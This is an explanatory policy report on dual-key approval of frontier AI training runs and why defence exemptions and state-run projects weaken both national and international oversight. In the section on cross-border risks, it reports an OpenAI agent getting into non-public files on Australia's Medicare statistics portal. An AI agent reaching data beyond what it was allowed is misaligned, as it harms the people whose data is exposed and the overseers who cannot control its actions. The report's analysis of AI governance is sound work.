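# State-run frontier AI projects and exemptions from dual-key approval

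## Two approvals for one training run, and the case where the state is the developer

Dual-key approval is a proposed rule under which a developer could start an AI training run above a set size only if both its national regulator (the national key) and an international agency (the international key) consented. The name comes from missile launches, in which two officers must turn separate keys. No country applies such a rule to AI and no treaty contains one. The closest proposals pair national licensing regulators with an international agency, and they are easiest to picture with a private company as the applicant. But governments also own, direct or commission frontier AI projects for their own use. In these projects, the developer's own government employs the national key-holder and can claim, on grounds of national defence, that the international agency should have no say.

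### Why regulators count operations

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. A frontier run is one at or near the largest size anyone has attempted, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform (floating-point operations, or FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

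Regulators want to know what a model will be able to do, but Belfield points out that governments often learn this only after training, or even after release. A developer can state the number of operations before training starts, because it follows from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. More computation also tends to go with more capability, so Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, treat the count as an "initial filter" that picks out the models worth a closer look. The chips are also hard to obtain, as Belfield notes that many steps of their supply chain have only one to three companies.

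A compute threshold turns the number of training operations into a legal trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity, such as training operations, with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The rule is crude because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed number becomes outdated. Partly for that reason, a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the developer instead of the model. Specialists also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or later fine-tuning as well.

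Another weakness matters more for state-run projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the existing threshold regimes has an independent technical way to check that declared figures are accurate or that developers have declared every relevant run. A regulator overseeing a company can use subpoenas, auditors and disgruntled staff instead, but these are much less available for a classified government run.

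### The thresholds now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that no comprehensive federal AI law has replaced it.

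Three US states have meanwhile passed frontier AI laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

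Both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are thresholds in use, and the American one may yet come down, since Sacks was objecting to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵, which he thought would burden smaller developers. Treaty proposals mostly start lower, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ in the review by Scholefield and colleagues. The European and American laws above require developers to give notice, publish information and carry out assessments, but none makes them wait for anyone's consent before training. Dual-key approval would require them to get two separate approvals first.

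### The procedure for a private company

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which include approval by some authority before training begins. Their details differ, but if a company planned a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a country with a threshold of 10²⁶, a dual-key procedure would go roughly as follows.

The company applies to its national regulator well before the planned start. The application lists the number of operations, the data centre, the capabilities the company expects, its protections against theft and the tests it will run during training. Belfield suggests including a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, modelled on the "safety case" that regulators require for nuclear power plants. The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would also require shutdown procedures for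 systems that turn out to pose unacceptable risk.

The national regulator then examines the file, perhaps with outside assessors, and approves the run, approves it with conditions or refuses it. A refusal ends the process. Belfield compares this review with the approval that governments already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Under ControlAI's scheme, the data centre would also need its own licence, with hardware tracking and checks on customers, so the regulator would not have to rely on the company's account of where the computation happens.

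If the national regulator consents, the file goes to the international body. That body could be a new agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or a network of national AI safety institutes, which Scholefield and colleagues prefer. Its reviewers would ask whether the national review met the common standard and whether other countries should have to bear the remaining risk. A treaty would need to settle how much of the company's confidential material goes with the file, whether silence after a deadline counts as consent, and whether the home state has a vote.

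It would also have to decide what the international body approves. Trager, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2023) proposed an international organisation that certifies whole state jurisdictions, rather than firms or projects, for compliance with common standards. Belfield's agency would monitor projects, though he regards the difference as a matter of degree. Dual-key approval in the strict sense needs oversight of individual projects, because certifying a country's regulatory system only establishes that its regulator is generally sound, and nobody abroad then examines the particular training run.

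The company can start the training run once it has both approvals. In the simplest design, only the law prevents it from starting without them. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also include licensing built into the chips' firmware, which could physically block a run that is missing an approval.

During training, evaluators test the model at intermediate stages, and the data centre reports how its chips are being used. Belfield describes a technique where an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The challenges don't reveal what the chips are computing.

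The last step is a stop order, and only the national regulator can enforce one directly. The regulator ControlAI proposes could shut systems down, withdraw licences and delete models, and AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* adds criminal liability for unlicensed training of very high-risk models, with the police or security services detecting it. An international body has no police, so it depends on somebody in the home country to switch off the machines. It can withdraw consent, tell its members, and perhaps trigger a penalty such as Belfield's proposed ban on exporting advanced chips to states without a certified regime.

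### What each key is for

The national key supplies jurisdiction, expertise and enforcement power. Only a state can compel a company on its territory to open its files or halt its work, and according to a Lawfare essay on AI licensing, no licensing regime can be effective without an empowered regulator with enough resources and expertise.

The international key protects other countries from a lenient home regulator. A government that hosts a frontier developer gains tax revenue, an industrial lead and possibly a military advantage, while the risks extend beyond its borders. It is therefore tempted to approve its own developers too easily, and its rivals, who expect this, have a reason to do the same. Risks have already crossed borders on a small scale. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics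 portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. An Australian review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, but an American company was testing the system and Australia had no say in how it did so.

However, a second approval takes time, exposes trade secrets to more people, and may give competitors a veto. The same article describes milder alternatives in a paper by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who opposes a licensing regime and argues instead for confidential notification to a regulator, risk assessment and restricted access to dangerous capabilities.

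Political demand for some outside check is nonetheless growing. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the UN Security Council to have frontier AI licensed like nuclear power (Stanciuc, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, 2026). In October he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Those duties fall well short of a power to refuse a training run.

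### The nuclear model

Most discussion of an international key draws on the example of the IAEA. The agency, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear research and sets and applies safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures that detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The five have only voluntary-offer agreements, in which each lists civil facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect. Under an Article 14 arrangement, safeguards stop applying for a time to material that a non-nuclear-weapon state uses for a permitted military purpose such as submarine propulsion. Interest in such submarines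 is spreading. *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a South Korean project that aims to launch its first vessel in the mid-2030s. The IAEA itself holds no key, because national authorities license reactors and the agency checks what happens to the material. An international body that could refuse a training run would therefore have more power over AI than the IAEA ordinarily has over nuclear energy.

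### When the applicant is a ministry

The developer could instead be a defence ministry that owns a classified data centre with 100,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor that also serves as a unit for comparing others. The ministry trains a general-purpose model there for 90 days, using about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is well over a threshold of 10²⁶, but only about a quarter of what Sacks attributed to the leading models. Later, the ministry offers the model to civilian agencies such as the tax office and the health service.

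Foreign governments would probably know that the data centre exists. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, the level above which satellites reliably detect data centres, and this site has ten times as many chips. But those governments would not know what the data centre was computing, or whether the run had crossed any threshold.

In the dual-key procedure, the ministry's application goes to a regulator that answers to the same government. The regulator may lack the security clearances to read it. If it does read it and has doubts, the people who could overrule it sit in the same cabinet as the defence minister, who wants the model. The stop order is also weaker, because the security services that might search for an unlicensed run now work for the government that ordered this one. The regulator's consent may still formally exist, but the national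 key is no longer independent.

The international key was meant to guard against a home regulator that is too lenient with its own side. But the state may invoke a defence exemption, a clause that takes military or national-security work out of a rule's scope, and then the international body never reviews the project. If the exemption is also a self-judging clause, the state decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and no outsider can contest the label "defence", even after a civilian agency such as the tax office starts using the model. A government that runs its own project can disable both keys with a single decision, although each key was meant to make up for faults in the other.

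## Government-run and government-contracted frontier AI projects

The defence ministry with 100,000 chips was a hypothetical example. No government has publicly announced its own frontier training run, and most government work with frontier AI starts from a model that a company has already trained. The arrangements differ in who trains the model and who holds it afterwards. Both differences matter because dual-key approval requires a training run to approve and an applicant who is responsible for it.

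| Form of involvement | Real case | Who does the training |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access to a company's model | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work | The company, for all its customers |
| Running a company's model on government systems | Claude, and later ChatGPT and Grok, in classified US military work | The company, before delivery |
| Training a company's model further on secret data | A Pentagon plan of March 2026 | The company, inside a data centre cleared for secret material |
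| Commissioning a new model | Genesis-Science-1, from the US Department of Energy and Arcee AI | The contractor, with government data and tests |
| Owning the laboratory | The Falcon models of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute | The state's own institute |
| Compelling a company by law | The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 | The company, under orders |

A government that only buys access to a company's AI does not have a state-run project, because it neither owns nor directs the work. The company would have applied for approval in the ordinary way before the government became a customer.

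### The Pentagon and its suppliers

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) called this a "commercial-first approach". In December the department opened GenAI.mil, which offers the companies' models to service members and civilian staff for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to a Pentagon press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

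In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model available for classified work. The government got access through third parties such as the data-analysis company Palantir and still had to follow Anthropic's usage policies, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's position was "all lawful uses", according to a source in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The talks failed, and eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* reports that the Pentagon ended the contract. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to foreign adversaries.

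The Pentagon also considered compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president demand information from industry and, when national defence requires it, make companies put government contracts ahead of other customers. President Biden's 2023 order used the information power to require developers to report large training runs. In February 2026, according to the Associated Press, defence officials warned Anthropic that they might use the Act to get Claude on their own terms, but they chose the supply-chain label instead. It is legally unsettled whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model without its safeguards, since the government would be demanding a product that the company does not sell. Congress must renew most of the Act's powers every few years.

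Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon over a designation made under a different law. In the majority opinion, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing national-security work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it.

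In May, while that case was running, eight companies agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and the open-model developer Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's security grades for cloud systems that hold classified and top-secret data. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorised to operate at those levels.

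By 10 September the Department of Defense had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him calling reliance on a single model a mistake, because the leading company changes every month. That is a reason to buy from several companies, and it weighs against a government laboratory, which would tie the department to one developer again. Government deployment also lags well behind commercial use. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

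The dispute matters to dual-key approval because Anthropic was, for a time, an outside check on what the state did with its model. It had no legal authority over the Pentagon and could only refuse terms, and the Pentagon responded by finding other suppliers. Some of them may accept closer direction. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract leaves it out. A government lawyer told the reporter that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. The document is still good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a say in how a model behaves as well as access to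 it.

### The claim that the Pentagon was building its own AI

In March 2026 several headlines, including TechCrunch's milder *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says*, suggested that the Pentagon had begun to build its own models. The reports stem from a Bloomberg interview with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said the department was pursuing "multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments". He added that engineering work had begun and that he expected the models to be in operational use very soon.

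The rest of the interview suggests that the engineering work involves installing an existing model rather than building one. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) describes an effort "to install a different large-language model", with the move away from Anthropic's products starting in a little over a month. That is too little time to train a frontier model from scratch. Stanley describes the environments, rather than the models, as belonging to the government. eWeek named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates, and by September military users of Maven, a Palantir system, were comparing ChatGPT with Grok.

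None of these statements or agreements describes the Pentagon training a model from scratch. A classified training run could still exist, since officials would have no reason to mention it to reporters. But it would need a very large data centre, which satellites can usually find. A government could hide the run more easily inside a rented commercial site.

### Training on classified data

In another plan from March 2026, the Pentagon intends to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified material, rather than only install finished models. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* cites a defence official quoted by MIT Technology Review. Engineers would place a copy of the company's model in a data centre accredited for secret work and train it further on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield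 assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first run tests on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. There is no public confirmation that classified training has started.

Existing classified systems let a model read secret documents to answer a question, without changing the model. Training on the documents changes the model's parameters and leaves traces of the documents in them, so the trained copy is also secret. A foreign inspector who tested it could extract fragments of intelligence, so the government has a serious reason to keep inspectors out, even if the training also made the model more dangerous.

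Whether the military version of a company's model needs approval also depends on how the drafters define a run. Further training on a collection of reports normally takes a small fraction of the operations used in the original training. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the military version takes another 10²⁴, and the threshold is 10²⁶. If the rule counts only the extra training, the military version is a hundred times below the threshold and is exempt. If the rule adds up all the training a model has received, as California's law does for later fine-tuning, the total is about three times the threshold and the military version is covered.

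A small-scale example comes from China. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt Meta's publicly downloadable Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta had no practical way to stop them. An approval rule that covered only the original training run would have applied to Meta but not to these researchers.

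### The Genesis Mission

The US government's largest public AI programme, the Genesis Mission, is civilian. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade by connecting AI systems with the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data. So far it mostly gives scientists access to models that companies have trained, though people have compared it to the Manhattan Project.

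The Genesis Mission's platform includes a "Model Access Gateway" through which a laboratory can choose a company's model and start work without its own procurement process, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The Energy Department has also made 278 awards to research teams from a $293 million funding round, in fields from chip design to fusion energy.

The exception is Genesis-Science-1, a new model for scientific computing. Arcee AI (2026), the small American company developing it, described the division of labour in a press release. Arcee secures the computing power, prepares the data, and trains and releases the model. Scientists at the national laboratories supply reviewed data, define research tasks, design the tests and judge the results. Arcee will publish the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone will be able to run it. Outside groups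 can also contribute, and the department plans to open a new window for contributions about every three months, according to Bennet (2026) in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*.

Under dual-key approval, Arcee would be the applicant for this run if it were large enough to need approval. The press release does not give the number of operations. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each piece of text, so training it takes much less computation than its size suggests. The government would have little reason to claim an exemption for a model it means to publish. The civilian label does not fully fit the programme, however, because *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists national security among its purposes, beside energy and basic science, and the shared computing system is called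 the American Science and Security Platform.

The Genesis Mission's funding is modest by the standards of the AI industry. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Most of the companies' share is computing time, model access and usage credits. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion of it, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million, according to FedScoop's October article *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. It is unclear how much of the agencies' $5 billion is new money. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has rebutted reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang's (2026) *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

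Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, less than half of what Nvidia alone has pledged. The department is operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding".

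Private spending is far larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for data centres, according to a Tom's Hardware count after their first-quarter results. The agencies' and companies' commitments to Genesis total about $7.5 billion, or 1% of that, and may cover several years. The four Pentagon contracts of 2025, at their maximum value, total about 0.1%. With budgets this small, a government can buy a great deal of access to frontier models, but it can't train them as fast as the companies do.

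### China and the United Arab Emirates

Other governments do own developers, and some of these developers publish enough to allow a rough estimate of the computation used in their training runs. Training a conventional language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. Two are used to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameter.

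The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. In 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a fifth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, and less than half of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The institute released smaller models over the next two years. It trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud service, so an American company supplied the machines for a state-run project in Abu Dhabi. The United States could have stopped the run through Amazon, without any international body, but it wouldn't have that option with a government that has its own data centre and a stock of chips.

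China's best-known models come from private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, but state-owned firms train models as well. China Telecom, a national telephone operator, released TeleChat2-115B in 2024 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. The company reports 115 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which implies about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, again below 10²⁵. TeleChat is a commercial product, and state ownership doesn't mean that a ministry directed the work, but a foreign regulator would struggle to distinguish the company from the government.

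Much less is publicly known about the Chinese military's AI work. ChatBIT shows that army researchers have adapted a fairly small foreign model, but not whether the army has trained a large model from scratch, how many advanced chips it controls, or whether private Chinese developers train models for it under contract. For both China and the United States, public estimates based on openly released models can only give a minimum for what the state has done.

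### How large a national project could be

These runs are small partly because no government has yet tried to concentrate its resources. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated how large a training run such a programme could support.

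Epoch assumed that the United States would spend the same share of its national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at their peaks, now well over $100 billion a year, and that the government would pool the chips in one project. On those assumptions, a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would be possible by the end of 2027. It would need chips equivalent to about 27 million H100s and more than 7 gigawatts of power, with newer chips using much less power per operation than the H100. The run would be about 740 times the size of the imaginary ministry's and 200 times Sacks's figure for the leading models of late 2026.

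The estimate is an upper limit based on money and hardware, and it assumes political support. Congress is far from granting the money, as the Senate's draft for Genesis shows. The comparison with private spending has also changed since 2025. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is already several times a Manhattan-scale budget, though it covers many data centres and services rather than a single training run. A government that wanted the largest possible run would therefore gain more from taking over or pooling the companies' chips than from buying its own, but it would need their agreement or a legal power to compel them.

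### Where the exemption question would start

On the public record, no government is close to a frontier training run of its own. TeleChat2, the largest run estimated here for a state-owned developer, is about 145 times smaller than the runs behind the leading models of late 2026, if Sacks' figure is right. The United States has the easiest route to the frontier because the companies with the chips and staff are already its suppliers. It could commission a run from one of them much faster than it could build a laboratory, and the public might not find out.

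The exemption question would probably arise earlier than that, with further training on classified data. Buying access and installing finished models don't raise it, since the company's original training run has already gone through approval. Genesis-Science-1 is a commissioned model, but it is openly published and needs no secrecy. Falcon and TeleChat come from state-owned developers, but both fall below the lowest threshold now in law. Only the Pentagon's plan combines a frontier model, secret data and a military customer, and it needs neither a new laboratory nor Manhattan-scale funding.

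A treaty's drafters would then have to decide whether the added training counts as part of the original run. If it doesn't, a military version of an approved model could go ahead without a second application or an exemption. If it does, the Pentagon would have to ask an international body for consent to train on its own intelligence reports, and it would almost certainly claim a defence exemption instead.

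## Why a national regulator's approval weakens when its own government is the developer

If the Pentagon claimed a defence exemption for training on its own intelligence reports, no international body would examine the run, and the home regulator would be the only remaining check. That check might still work, since government departments sometimes obey their own watchdogs, and a few have done so for decades with good results. Whether a regulator could stop its own defence ministry depends on what normally makes a refusal effective, and on how much of that still applies when the applicant is part of the same government.

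### Five things behind a refusal

A national regulator can stop a private company's training run if it has the legal power to refuse, its officials can refuse without losing their jobs, its staff have the clearance and skill to judge the application, it has the real facts, and ignoring a refusal would harm the company more than obeying it. All five conditions are in doubt for the imaginary defence ministry's classified run.

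A national regulator may have no legal power over its own government's project. British courts presume that an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown (the state) unless its wording makes clear that it does. American courts hold that the federal government cannot be fined unless Congress has explicitly waived its immunity. A licensing law that forbids "any person" to train above the threshold could therefore fail to cover the ministry, even if it contains no defence exemption.

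The regulator's staff would also need security clearances, and the government that wants the model decides who gets them. In the United States, a Pentagon agency carries out the background checks for most of the federal government. Access to the most secret programmes also requires permission from their own managers, so a project seeking approval could in effect choose its examiners. The regulator could end up with cleared lawyers but no cleared engineers to examine the model.

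A ministry employee who takes a classified file to an uncleared regulator commits a crime, so the regulator mostly sees what the ministry chooses to show it.

Penalties lose their force because a fine on a ministry moves money from one government account to another, and the ministry has no share price or customers to lose. Prison sentences for its officials would still deter them, but the prosecutors work for the same government. A regulator's official also risks dismissal for refusing the defence minister, rather than the complaint to the minister that could follow from refusing a company.

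### The cost of a weak key

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The numbers are an illustration, since nobody has measured how often either key would catch a dangerous run. Suppose that each key has a 0.6 probability of stopping one, and that the two bodies judge independently. The run gets through only if both miss it:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Now suppose that the applicant is a ministry and the national key's probability of catching a dangerous run drops to 0.05, while the international key still works as before. The chance that both keys miss the run rises from 0.16 to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If the state also claims a defence exemption, the international key no longer applies and the chance rises to 0.95. The exemption would do less damage if the national key were sound, since the chance of missing the run would then be 0.4.

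Moderate damage to each of the five conditions can cause the drop from 0.6 to 0.05. Suppose the national key stops a run only if all five hold. If each holds with probability 0.9, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If each probability falls to 0.55, that chance falls to 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05, so the regulator almost never stops a run even though each condition is still more likely than not to hold.

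The multiplication probably makes the national key look weaker than it would be, because meeting one condition makes the others more likely to be met. For example, officials who can't lose their jobs are more likely to insist on seeing the files. Treating the two keys as independent makes them look stronger together than they would be, since the international body would work from a file that the home government had prepared. If the ministry's redactions cut the international key's chance of catching a problem from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance that both keys miss it, with a weak national key, would be 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67, even without an exemption.

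### A president on both sides

Until recently, Congress could protect some American regulators from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its founding law let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these grounds, telling them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal describes the dismissals as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals with loyalists, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* counts at least eight independent agencies whose members sued over their removal.

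In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing rules with the force of law, investigating businesses and ruling on their compliance, and suing in federal court. An agency that licensed training runs would need at least the first two. Congress could still give its head a seven-year term, but the president could end it at any time.

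The Court left room for two exceptions. The first is for the Federal Reserve, because of its historical link to the early national banks, which presidents did not fully control. An AI regulator has no such link. On the same day, the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove, stay in office during her lawsuit, by five votes to four according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*. The second exception is for offices without executive power, such as bodies that only investigate and inform Congress. Congress could probably protect officials from removal if they inspected the ministry's run and reported on it, but not if they could stop it.

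The majority's best argument is that commissioners whom nobody can fire aren't accountable to voters, while a president who controls them takes the blame for what they do. That is a serious point in ordinary regulation, but it is much weaker for a classified training run, because voters can't blame a president for a decision they never hear about. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling produced "a President who emerges with far greater power than ever before". Even before the ruling, in June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, although the law protected him in the same words as the FTC's commissioners.

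It is also difficult for one federal agency to enforce the law against another because the president controls both. The Justice Department has maintained since the 1980s that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can't sue another executive agency, because courts decide disputes between real opponents and the president would be on both sides. A 1978 executive order instead sends disagreements about pollution at federal sites to the White House budget office.

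Congress has waived some of the federal government's immunity from fines. When Ohio tried to fine the Department of Energy over a uranium plant at Fernald, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the federal government had not given up its immunity. Later that year, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal agencies under hazardous-waste law and lets the EPA issue orders against them. A government can therefore make its own agencies pay fines, but the enforcer in the Fernald case was a state, not another part of the federal government. A state would have little chance of enforcing its AI law against a classified Pentagon project.

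Enforcement against federal contractors may also become more centralised. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force that coordinates all its criminal and civil AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. This may just prevent duplicated work, but political appointees could also hear early about a case against a company that trains models for the Pentagon.

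### The Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons sites

The United States government spent many years regulating dangerous technology that it was also developing. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the nuclear weapons programme in 1947, and from 1954 it had to both promote and license private nuclear power. These roles soon conflicted. In 1956 a consortium led by the electricity company Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's safety advisers said they lacked the evidence to call the design safe at that site, but the commission issued the construction permit and at first withheld their report. The reactor suffered a partial fuel meltdown in 1966, without harm to the public.

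By the early 1970s, researchers from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories were testifying that its rules for emergency reactor cooling rested on weak evidence. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and weapons.

The split of 1974 mostly covered civilian power. The weapons sites kept regulating their own nuclear safety, with bad results. The Hanford site in Washington state holds about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers lost around two million pounds of mercury, much of it in the 1950s. The department knew the figures by 1977 but released them only in 1983, after a local newspaper asked. The government estimates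 that cleaning up all the sites will cost more than $500 billion.

Secrecy, urgency and the lack of an outside inspector caused much of the damage. In June 1989 FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, the Department of Energy's plutonium factory near Denver. Rockwell, which ran the plant under contract, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no one at the department. The raid is evidence that one part of a government can act against another, but it came after almost four decades of production.

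Congress tried a middle course in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can inspect the weapons sites and send recommendations to the secretary of energy, who must publicly accept or reject them and give reasons. It can't license a plant, fine anyone or stop work. Secretaries have accepted most recommendations at least in part, which suggests that having to respond in public has some influence on them. But in 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order that narrowed the board's access to its sites and documents, and Congress had to pass a law in 2019 to restore it. A regulator that can't withhold a licence depends on the people it inspects to cooperate, or on legislators to step in when they don't.

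The US Department of Energy came closest to accepting a real licensing authority in the 1990s. In 1995, an expert committee set up by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary recommended that outside bodies regulate nearly all nuclear safety at the department's sites. O'Leary agreed, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) piloted the idea at three sites. The NRC's staff concluded that it could regulate such sites without major changes to its rules. Bill Richardson, a later energy secretary, dropped the plan in 1999.

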